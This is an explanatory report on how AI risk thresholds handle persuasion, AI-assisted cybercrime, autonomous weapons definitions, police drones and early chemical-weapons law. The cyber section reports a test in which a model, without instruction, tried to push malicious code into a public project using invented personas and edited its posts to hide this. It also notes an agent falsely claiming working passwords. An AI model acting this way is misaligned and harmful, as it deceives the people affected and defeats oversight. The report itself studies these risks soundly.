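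Google's studies do not measure influence in ordinary use either. The model had a hidden goal in both AI conditions, so the 8.8 per cent figure does not show how often it would manipulate people without being asked to persuade them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Monitoring users offers little protection against this, because the company itself would be responsible. Independent tests would help more. Google has published the materials for its manipulation studies, so outside researchers could rerun them without the hidden goal and measure which way people's opinions move.

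## Which cyber harms fall between the categories?

Cyber thresholds mostly miss the harms that people and companies usually suffer online, such as fraud, extortion and stolen data. These crimes tend to hurt one victim at a time, while the thresholds describe exceptional attacks. None of the main AI-assisted hacking campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 and 2026 would clearly have met California's definition of catastrophic risk. Tests of hacking ability give some warning of smaller hacking crimes, because these require the same skills as exceptional attacks. The tests give much less warning of fraud, which depends more on deceiving people than on breaking into computers.

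### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to running cyber operations at scale. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting valuable software flaws. One way to reach the Critical level is to develop, without human help, working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

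Google has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically test whether a model could enable new attacks that get past current defences, or greatly reduce the expertise needed for a sophisticated operation. The Forum is mainly concerned with critical infrastructure, and it puts large-scale economic damage at tens of billions of dollars.

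The rules differ in how they treat many small attacks at once. Suppose a model lets one criminal break into 5,000 small businesses and take $20,000 from each, or $100 million in total.

- OpenAI's High level could cover the model, because the level depends on what a model can automate and not on the size of each theft.
- Google's level probably would not. Expected harm can be a sum over many attacks, but a break-in at one small business is hardly "high impact".
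- California's definition would not cover the thefts. The total is too small, the thefts are probably not a single incident, and a human is in charge.
- The EU Code covers attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated. This campaign is large, but the individual break-ins might be quite simple.

None of these thresholds is designed for a case where a man uses a model to get into his former partner's messages, because there is only one victim, even though she may be in serious danger.

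### What victims lose

American crime figures give an idea of how much harm falls below the thresholds. *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that the FBI counted $17.7 billion in online fraud losses in 2025, almost 85 per cent of all reported losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists investment fraud as the costliest type, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment, was second at $3 billion. Romance and confidence scams cost $929 million, and data breaches $435 million.

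The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of almost $893 million. PPC Land explains that analysts counted a complaint only if the victim mentioned AI. Many victims don't know whether a criminal used it, so the real figure is probably higher. But some of these frauds would presumably have succeeded without AI.

Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, spread over 4,356 complaints. The average loss was about $145,000, enough to ruin many families. But California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, and it would take nearly 6,900 losses of that size to reach it. All the AI-related losses the FBI recorded nationwide in 2025 total less than $1 billion.

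### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of California's threshold.

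Ransom and property damage are both poor measures of this kind of harm. Stolen bank deposits should count as property in California, but if a thief copies a hospital's patient records, the hospital still has them. A court might decide that the hospital had lost little or no property, even if a million patients had lost their privacy. It is also unclear whether the cost of investigating the breach and warning patients would count.

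Data theft meets one of the usual criteria for including a risk in a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks suit harms that are instantaneous or potentially irreversible, and nobody can make a leaked medical history secret again. Most data theft is still left out because it falls below the severity threshold.

A case three months later had much less human involvement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for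 one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

The operators made the most important decisions, even though ten minutes is not much time. California's human oversight condition would therefore probably exclude the attack, even if it had caused $2 billion in damage.

The condition makes sense for a model that has slipped out of control, since a responsible person watching it could stop it, but supervision by an attacker doesn't make the victims any safer. In this case it probably made the attack more effective, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results.

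### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger cases. The ShinyHunters affiliates in the table are criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to a loose group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it.

| Case | Reported scale | What humans did |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | More than a terabyte of data from one company; data from about 200 customers of a second and thousands of customers of a third | Set general goals and made the threats; in one breach, AI agents did nearly all the rest |
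| Russian-speaking extortionist | 26 gigabytes from one victim; $1.5–2.5 million sought | Directed some attacks and left others to run unsupervised |
| French-speaking hacktivist | At least 14 organisations breached, out of 42 tracked | Chose political targets, with agents doing much of the work |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Made each targeting decision |

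Anthropic reports no deaths in these campaigns and no loss close to $1 billion. One of the ShinyHunters breaches comes closest to a single disaster. The criminals broke into a software supplier, then took data from thousands of organisations it supplied. California could reasonably treat this as one incident, because all the thefts followed from one break-in. The other campaigns look more like strings of separate crimes.

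The oversight condition is harder to apply here than in 2025 because some of the agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision. But people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. A developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight, and the law does not specify how much oversight is enough.

Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster, but a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. A rule that covers only autonomous attacks will miss some of the worst ones.

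The hacktivist's campaign shows how poorly financial losses and injury counts can measure a loss of privacy. Working alone, the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then combined stolen material with older leaks, including health identifiers and justice system data, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Those people could face harassment or violence for years. The harm would stay below California's threshold unless more than 50 of them were killed or seriously hurt in one incident.

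Some surveillance involves no cyberattack in the usual sense. Anthropic banned a user who had built a monitoring system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The user removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. A hacking threshold fits this case poorly because the customer was a government collecting data from its own country's mobile networks. The EU Code would at least require a developer to consider this risk when looking for threats to fundamental rights. The ban came too late to stop the system, which runs on local computers with another model.

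### A model that attacked without being told to

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

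In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had not told the model to deceive anyone, and its staff were not watching the runs live. Some faulty instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the model also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure how far the model understood that its targets were real.

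No deaths or losses resulted, so California would not treat the event itself as a catastrophe. Anthropic probably would not have had to report it there, because the law's rule on deception without harm covers a model that deceives its own developer, and this one deceived a stranger. But the event is good evidence of a risk that the law does cover. Malicious code in widely used software could cost far more than $1 billion in a single incident, with no human directing the attack.

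California's definition therefore fits this near miss better than it fits the extortion and espionage that have caused most of the harm so far. That is a defensible choice for a law about catastrophes, since criminals who want money have a reason to keep their victims in business, and that restraint may be absent when a model malfunctions.

Other tests besides the UK one have gone wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking exercises that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also compared its case to OpenAI's 21 July security disclosure.

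### When hacking and persuasion mix

While working on a hacking problem, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a person. Criminals often manipulate people to break into systems. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used phone calls and fake websites to trick employees into giving them access. A hacking test that starts with the model already inside a network would miss that step, and so would a persuasion test that measures political opinions.

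Google's framework treats hacking and manipulation as separate domains, and each level requires severe harm. A model that was moderately good at both could stay below both levels, even if the combination made it much more useful to a criminal. Google says it considers abilities that matter in several domains, such as reasoning and tool use, but its examples do not include persuasion.

Some schemes need almost no hacking. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Claude helped them invent careers, prepare for interviews and do the work, which they seemed unable to do alone. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year for its weapons programmes. A cyber threshold would not cover a false CV, and a manipulation threshold is meant for larger effects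 than misleading one recruiter. The employer may also have lost little property, because it receives working code in return for the salary.

In practice, misuse investigators handle most of these mixed cases. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team works on hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and scams, so it does not have to decide a case's category before acting. It bans the accounts, improves the company's filters and passes information to the authorities. Its authority comes from the Usage Policy, and Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for hacking or fraud.

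OpenAI's tests, the UK institute's criminal misuse team and the EU Code's rules on harmful manipulation also cover fraud to some extent. California's human oversight condition excludes most of it, because fraudsters usually oversee their own schemes.

### Do hacking tests catch smaller crimes?

Defenders of high thresholds can reply that a test for catastrophic hacking also warns of a model's ability to do ordinary hacking. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a power company's systems can probably find one in a dentist's. Once a model crosses the threshold, the added safeguards protect the dentist too, because a filter that blocks malicious code blocks it whoever the target is.

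The evidence supports this for the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of the group's automated systems found more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took students' personal data from an education company. A good test of whether a model could threaten critical infrastructure would measure much the same ability to find flaws.

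Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was building tools for attacks, such as malware, which accounted for 67.3 per cent of the accounts (about 560), according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Hacking tests can measure the skill that these users wanted. However, Anthropic sampled only accounts that had broken its cyber rules, so the figure doesn't show how many fraudsters needed the same skill.

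The reply is weaker when a crime needs less ability than the threshold requires. The hackers in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Stronger safeguards on those models may be part of the reason. But the campaigns relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and none depended on an entirely new technique. A developer that added safeguards only when a model could break into the best-defended systems would have acted too late to protect these victims. OpenAI's High level suits these cases better than its Critical level because High includes automating a whole operation.

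A model's score on hacking tests is a poor measure of how well it could carry out impersonation or most kinds of fraud. A model that fails every hacking test could still write a convincing message from a supposed supplier that has "changed banks", or keep up an affectionate conversation with a lonely person for months. Models could do both well before they could run a complex intrusion.

A fraud threshold might not help much either. If a weak, freely available model can already write scam messages, holding back a stronger one will not save many victims. It would make more sense to test whether a new model makes fraud much cheaper or more successful, for example by having it run hundreds of conversations at once. For other fraud, banks that check unusual payments and developers that ban fraudsters can probably do more than restrictions on a model's release.

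### Does criminal law fill the gap?

Another reply is that hacking, extortion and fraud are already crimes. This is a good reason not to make an AI safety law cover every stolen password. Police can arrest someone for fraud without a new definition of catastrophic risk, and lawmakers do not usually regulate a general-purpose tool according to each crime it could help someone commit.

Law enforcement works best when the police can find the offender. In 2025, Anthropic banned a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller seemed unable to build it without Claude's help. British police could in principle arrest this person, but they have little chance of arresting a Russian or Chinese intelligence officer, or a North Korean worker using a false name.

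Criminal law also deals mainly with the offender, and does not usually require the developer to test a model beforehand or to tell anyone that 17 organisations have become victims. Anthropic published its cases voluntarily, and a competitor that found similar ones could often stay silent. In the UK test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person into accepting malicious code. It is unclear who the offender would be, because a court cannot convict a model and the people who ran the test had not intended the deception.

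## Do rules on lethal autonomous weapons reach systems that do not kill?

They partly do. In September 2026, governments at the United Nations agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The description covers a weapon that can kill, even when someone uses it only to destroy a radar, but it probably leaves out weapons that cannot kill.

Two other limits exclude more systems than the word "lethal" does. The text applies only to armed conflict, not to ordinary policing, peacetime border control or private security. It also excludes weapons for which a human operator chooses the specific target, as with most armed police robots and less-lethal drones so far.

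### The talks and the word "lethal"

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting.

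Broadly, a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. For example, an army might send a drone to patrol 50 square kilometres and attack any enemy tank it finds. A person chose the type of target, but the drone's software chooses which tank to hit and when.

Delegates disagreed about whether such a weapon also had to be lethal, and about what "lethal" would mean. Under the group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the weapon only had to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks. A separate clause confirmed that a LAWS "used in a way that does not result in loss of life" would still count, for example if it damaged objects or injured people. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that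 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also removed text defining "lethal".

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to drop the word "lethal". It argued in *Box I* (2025) that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. A rifle bullet can kill, wound or miss, and the rifle is the same in each case. The coalition's definition, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), covers any system that detects a target with sensors and applies force to it without an immediate human command, so it would include an autonomous robot that fired rubber bullets.

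Several military powers wanted to narrow the text instead. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the final session, records their proposals:

- The United States, India and Israel wanted the definition to require that a system engage its target "with lethal force".
- Russia preferred "causing death to a person". It argued that the group's mandate concerned lethal systems, and that the draft would also cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure.
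- China wanted to cover only systems designed to kill people.
- India and Israel also favoured "designed to", and Israel argued that earlier protocols to the same convention already used such wording.

China later supported its position with the example of a device that lights up a battlefield, which might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. A definition based only on what a system can do could cover that device, even though hardly anyone would call it a killer robot. This objection is reasonable, because almost any heavy or fast-moving object can kill.

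But wording based on a weapon's design purpose has a more serious problem. Norway pointed out that makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, such as an explosion, and not specifically to kill people. Soldiers can then use that effect for several purposes. A state could describe an autonomous missile as a weapon against vehicles, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise. The Chair gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks.

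Opponents also objected to making death part of the definition. France noted that international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, does not define lethality. Norway said it would be impractical if nobody could tell whether a weapon was a lethal autonomous weapons system until someone had fired it.

On the first afternoon of the session, the Chair proposed adding "with lethal force" and keeping the clause on non-lethal use. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. The law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, so it would be odd for the weapon's status to depend on whether the victim lived. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair replied that the group needed the words to reach consensus. South Korea and Australia had already supported this kind of compromise. In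 Australia's view, the addition would only require a weapon to be capable of lethal force, and armies could still use such a weapon non-lethally.

### What paragraph 25 covers

The group adopted its report on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the definition in paragraph 25. To count as a LAWS, a system must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without a human operator stepping in. The main definition in the December draft did not mention loss of life.

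Read alone, the new words could suggest that the definition covers a system only if someone dies. The Chair tried to rule this out in a formal statement before the report was adopted. He said that "is capable of" applied to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on design purpose or primary function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. He also asked delegates to read the definition together with the clause on a system's effects.

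On this reading, a weapon has to be able to kill, but it doesn't have to be designed or used to kill. The table applies three versions of the definition to systems that choose their own targets in war. The answers are inferences from the wording.

| System | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text | China's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks radars with explosives | Yes | Yes; the explosives can kill | Probably not |
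| Robot that fires rubber bullets | Probably | Probably; rubber bullets can kill | No |
| Drone that fires an electroshock device | Probably | Unclear; deaths are rare | No |
| Jammer that disables small drones | Only if it counts as a weapon | Probably not | No |

The final text is therefore narrower than the December draft but much broader than China's version. It may even cover some less-lethal weapons, since these are meant to carry a low risk of death rather than none. Governments could still dispute how likely death has to be before a weapon counts as "capable" of causing it.

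Sari calls the definition a mixed success. He notes that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component had to be necessary for the weapon to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have fallen outside that definition, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that components operate together. Sari argues that it could therefore cover sensors and software that might contribute to an autonomous attack, even if they are not weapons themselves. The Chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

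Paragraph 25 does not cover a weapon if the people carrying out the attack have already chosen its specific target or group of targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross worried about the word "group". If a commander could choose "tanks" as a group, the exclusion would cover a drone that selected which tank to destroy without human input. The Chair put on record that a group means something like a particular formation that the attackers have identified, not a whole class of targets.

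The definition also has a limit unrelated to lethality. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier version would not have covered AI systems that recommend targets to a human, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Paragraph 25 probably does not cover such systems either if a person then chooses the target and fires, even though they may contribute to far more deaths than an autonomous drone.

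### Does the definition matter?

Paragraph 25 only identifies the weapons that any later prohibitions or rules would apply to, as Pakistan stressed. France added that a weapon outside the definition remains subject to the law of war. For example, an army may not deliberately attack civilians with a stun weapon, whether or not the weapon is a LAWS. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of any new weapon, including a less-lethal one.

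This is the best defence of a narrow definition, but it does not cover rules that would apply only to LAWS. The December draft, for instance, recommended testing them in realistic simulations, limiting how long and over what area they operate, and making sure people could deactivate them in time. These precautions would not apply to a weapon outside the definition unless another rule required them. Norway therefore argued for starting with a broad definition, because it would be easier to narrow later than to widen. India was concerned that too broad a text could hamper civilian technology, since many of the components also have peaceful uses.

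In its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments not to narrow paragraph 25. It also proposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that target people directly. The ban would cover any LAWS that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The injury would not have to be fatal. An autonomous robot that fired rubber bullets at people would be banned if it qualified as a LAWS.

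The ICRC also wanted to limit other autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus might carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon still searching for it could attack while the children are aboard. The December draft included a similar limit, but the July 2026 draft report did not.

Other participants were disappointed with the result too. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important last-minute changes. Turkey accepted the text only as a technical reference and said the work should not lead to a binding instrument.

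### An instrument of uncertain force

Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the September agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The convention's review conference followed in Geneva in November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

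In Løvold's account, the proposal weakened over the final night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

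The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting ends, according to the legal news service JURIST. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

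The instrument's scope also remains open. The Chair repeatedly described paragraph 25 as a working characterisation, and a companion clause allows later changes, so "lethal" could become more or less restrictive over the next two years. Each party will still be able to veto the result.

### The larger exclusion

Even if governments dropped the word "lethal", the instrument would probably not cover a police drone at a demonstration, because the definition is limited to the scope of the convention, which concerns armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars but excluded riots, isolated acts of violence and similar disturbances.

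Suppose a company sells an autonomous drone that fires rubber bullets at people. If an army uses it in a war, the drone is arguably a lethal autonomous weapon system. If a city's police use the same drone on rioters, paragraph 25 does not apply, even if someone dies. It also does not apply if a mining company uses the drone against strikers, or if border guards use it against migrants in peacetime.

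The ICRC warned that if armies develop autonomous weapons for use against people, police and other security forces may acquire them too. It believes their use would probably conflict with human rights law, which requires force to be absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Human Rights Watch expects law enforcement to use autonomous weapons, and stresses that human rights law applies in both peace and war.

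Governments could deal with policing in another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, which held consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025 and can adopt resolutions without consensus. But its resolutions are not usually binding, and a separate treaty might not attract the states that most want these weapons.

### The Pentagon's broader rule

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It is broader than the UN text in that it covers autonomous weapons whether the force they use is lethal or non-lethal. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, cites the version of 25 January 2023.

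Under that version, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Whether a non-lethal system needs approval depends on its target and on the kind of system it is:

- A robot that fires a stun device at intruders without an operator choosing them needs senior approval, because its targets are people.
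- A jammer that chooses which enemy drones to disrupt does not need this approval. The directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, meaning force that works without a physical blow, such as some electronic attacks.
- An unarmed surveillance drone falls outside the directive, even if it finds people for someone else to attack.
- Autonomous cyber capabilities also fall outside, even if one could shut down a hospital's power supply.

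The jammer exemption is fairly easy to defend, because a drone that loses its signal usually causes financial loss rather than deaths. The cyber exclusion is harder to explain by severity, because a cyberattack can do more damage than a stun device. This exclusion does not necessarily leave a gap, since other policies govern military cyber operations, but the public can see less of those policies.

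The directive also requires hardware and software checks and realistic trials for weapons within its scope, including the jammer that needs no senior approval. The Pentagon therefore requires testing for non-lethal autonomous weapons without treating all of them as equally dangerous. But the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to a city police department, and the Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress.

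### Drones and robots outside war

Police and security forces have used or proposed armed robots for years. In an early case, in July 2016, Dallas police used an explosive carried by a remotely controlled robot to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots in a similar way in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after public protests.

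In June 2022, Axon, which makes Taser electroshock weapons, announced plans for a less-lethal drone with an electroshock device. The announcement came nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon proposed placing the drones in schools, where a human operator would use them to stop an attacker. Its ethics board had recently voted 8–4 against even a limited trial with police. Axon paused the project within days, and nine board members resigned.

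Other companies and governments have gone further with similar systems.

| Date and place | System | Status or use |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, South Africa | Desert Wolf's Skunk, a drone that fires pepper balls | The maker said a mining company had ordered 25 |
| 2018, Gaza border | Israeli drones that drop tear gas | Security forces used them on Palestinian protesters |
| 2022, Hebron | A remote-controlled turret for stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets | The Israeli army installed it at a checkpoint as a trial |
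| 2024, northern India | Police drones that drop tear gas | Police used them on farmers marching towards Delhi |
| 2025, Florida | Campus Guardian Angel's school drones, which carry an irritant | State lawmakers funded a trial |

People operate all these systems remotely, though software can help fly or aim them. The turret in Hebron, for example, uses image processing to lock on to a target. Paragraph 25 would exclude most of these systems even in a war, because a person chooses whom to attack. A rule that included them would need to cover force used remotely as well as autonomy.

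A school drone that already recognises and follows people may need little new hardware to choose a target itself. The company could add that feature through a software update after a city had approved the remotely operated version, so an approval that covers only the original equipment could soon be out of date.

### What law covers them, and what testing it requires

Human rights law applies to less-lethal force by the state, whether an officer applies it by hand or with a drone. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of force call for careful evaluation of non-lethal incapacitating weapons to reduce the risk to bystanders. The UN's more detailed 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons recommends legal review and independent testing before police use them. Neither document is a treaty, so neither is legally binding on its own.

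American courts mostly review police force after it has happened, asking whether it was reasonable under the Constitution. That standard does not require a city to test a drone before buying it, and generally no federal body has to approve a less-lethal weapon as safe before police can use it.

US aviation law also bars people from flying a drone equipped with a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. The term covers things that can readily cause death or serious bodily injury, so it is unclear whether an irritant spray would count. This limit is also based on severity and raises the same difficulty as the word "capable" in paragraph 25.

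In 2015, a North Dakota legislator proposed banning weapons on police drones. Following lobbying on behalf of police, lawmakers limited the ban to lethal weapons, so it did not cover close substitutes such as electroshock devices and tear gas. The law alone does not prove that police later bought any of these.

A 2021 California law covers military-style police equipment whether or not it kills. Police need approval from their local elected body for a list of equipment that includes drones, ground robots, tear gas and rubber bullet launchers. They must also publish a policy for its use and report on it every year, but the law does not require a safety test. San Francisco's vote on lethal robots took place under this law, which gave the public a chance to object before police used them.

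Britain has a stronger testing requirement. Before police can use a new type of less-lethal weapon, a government laboratory tests it, an independent scientific committee assesses the medical risks, and ministers then decide whether to authorise it. A government can therefore require testing without first classifying a weapon as lethal.

An autonomous system would need further tests, because measuring the strength of an electric shock does not show how often software would mistake a teacher for a gunman. Testers would have to test the whole system in crowded corridors, in poor light and with people running in different directions. They would also have to check what happens when the connection to the operator fails.

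### Would such systems save lives?

Supporters of less-lethal robots make a serious case that a drone could reach a gunman before the police do, and that an officer operating it from a safe place would have no need to shoot in self-defence. During the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, police waited more than 70 minutes before confronting the attacker. If an irritant or electric shock had delayed him for part of that time, some of the children he killed might have survived.

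Evidence from ordinary policing gives some support to the claim that less-lethal weapons reduce injuries. In a 2009 study of more than 24,000 uses of force by 12 American police agencies, MacDonald and colleagues found that people were less likely to be hurt when officers used pepper spray or a Taser rather than physical force. The comparison is imperfect because officers may choose different methods for different kinds of encounter.

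It is less clear that these weapons replace guns. Chicago gave Tasers to many more patrol officers in 2010. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that injuries to police fell afterward but injuries to civilians did not, and they found no evidence that officers used their guns less.

A trial in London suggests that carrying a less-lethal weapon can increase the use of force. Ariel and colleagues (2019) randomly chose shifts on which City of London Police officers would carry Tasers. Officers on those shifts used force 48 per cent more often than officers on other shifts, although they fired the Tasers only twice during the year. The researchers suggested that the sight of a weapon might make people more aggressive. That could also be true of a drone hovering over a crowd, though it may not be true of one hidden in a school ceiling.

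The injuries can also be severe. In 2017, Haar and colleagues reviewed published research on crowd-control weapons. Among 1,984 people injured by rubber bullets and similar projectiles, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Among 5,131 people injured by chemical irritants, two died and 58 were permanently disabled. These figures overstate the risk of any single use, because the studies mostly counted people whose injuries were bad enough to record. But they show that irritants and rubber bullets carry very different risks, even though police call both less-lethal.

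The effect of a drone would depend largely on what police would have done without it. Suppose a force uses drones instead of guns in four incidents a year, saving two people who would otherwise have been shot dead. If it also uses irritant drones on 2,000 people whom officers would otherwise have left alone or talked to, and 1 per cent of them are seriously injured, that adds 20 serious injuries. A city could reasonably allow police to use drones to respond to armed attacks but ban them for crowd control, though it would need records of both uses to know whether that was the right choice.

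## What did narrow wording do to the control of chemical weapons?

Narrow wording gave Germany a legal excuse for its chlorine attack of April 1915, but it probably did not cause the attack. German lawyers also found reasons to set aside an existing, broader ban on poison. In 1993 governments adopted a much wider definition, which covers every toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose. Arguments about scope are now mostly about the permitted purposes, especially law enforcement.

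### What the 1899 Declaration left free

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Projectiles are fired or thrown, so the promise did not mention gas released from a container on the ground. The phrase "sole object", an early form of design-purpose wording, also let a government argue that a shell was lawful if it scattered metal fragments as well as gas.

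The text, which the ICRC publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, had other limits. It applied only in wars between countries that had joined it, and it lapsed once a country that had not joined entered the war on either side. The United States never joined the declaration, so the promise would have lapsed in any case when the country entered the First World War in 1917.

The same conference also adopted a wider rule in Article 23(a) of its regulations on land warfare, which prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons", however the poison reached its victims. Governments renewed the regulations in 1907, and Article 23(e) of that version prohibited weapons and materials calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

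### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released 170 tonnes of chlorine from more than 5,700 cylinders along a four-mile line, according to History News Network. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* puts the amount at 150 to 168 tonnes. The wind carried the gas into trenches held by French, Algerian, British and Canadian soldiers, who had no protection.

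The army used cylinders to save ammunition, though they look like a way around the word "projectiles". Fritz Haber, the chemist in charge, proposed them for that reason but would have preferred artillery shells. As 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes, Germany had already fired chemical shells in October 1914 on the Western Front and in January 1915 against the Russians at Bolimów. They had little effect. Germany would hardly have begun with shells if it was trying to obey a ban on gas shells, unless it was relying on the words "sole object".

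Most of the legal defence came later. The legal historian Miloš Vec reports in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017) that no surviving document explains the German decision. Haber told a parliamentary committee in 1923 that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, had apparently reviewed the legality of gas himself and had no doubts. After the war, German writers offered several defences:

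- The 1899 Declaration did not apply. Even gas shells were lawful, because their main purpose was to make the enemy harmless and not to spread gas.
- The 1907 regulations did not apply either. They were binding only if every country at war had joined them, and some had not.
- Gas was not "poison" in the sense of Article 23(a), and it caused no unnecessary suffering.
- France had used gas first, so Germany was entitled to retaliate.

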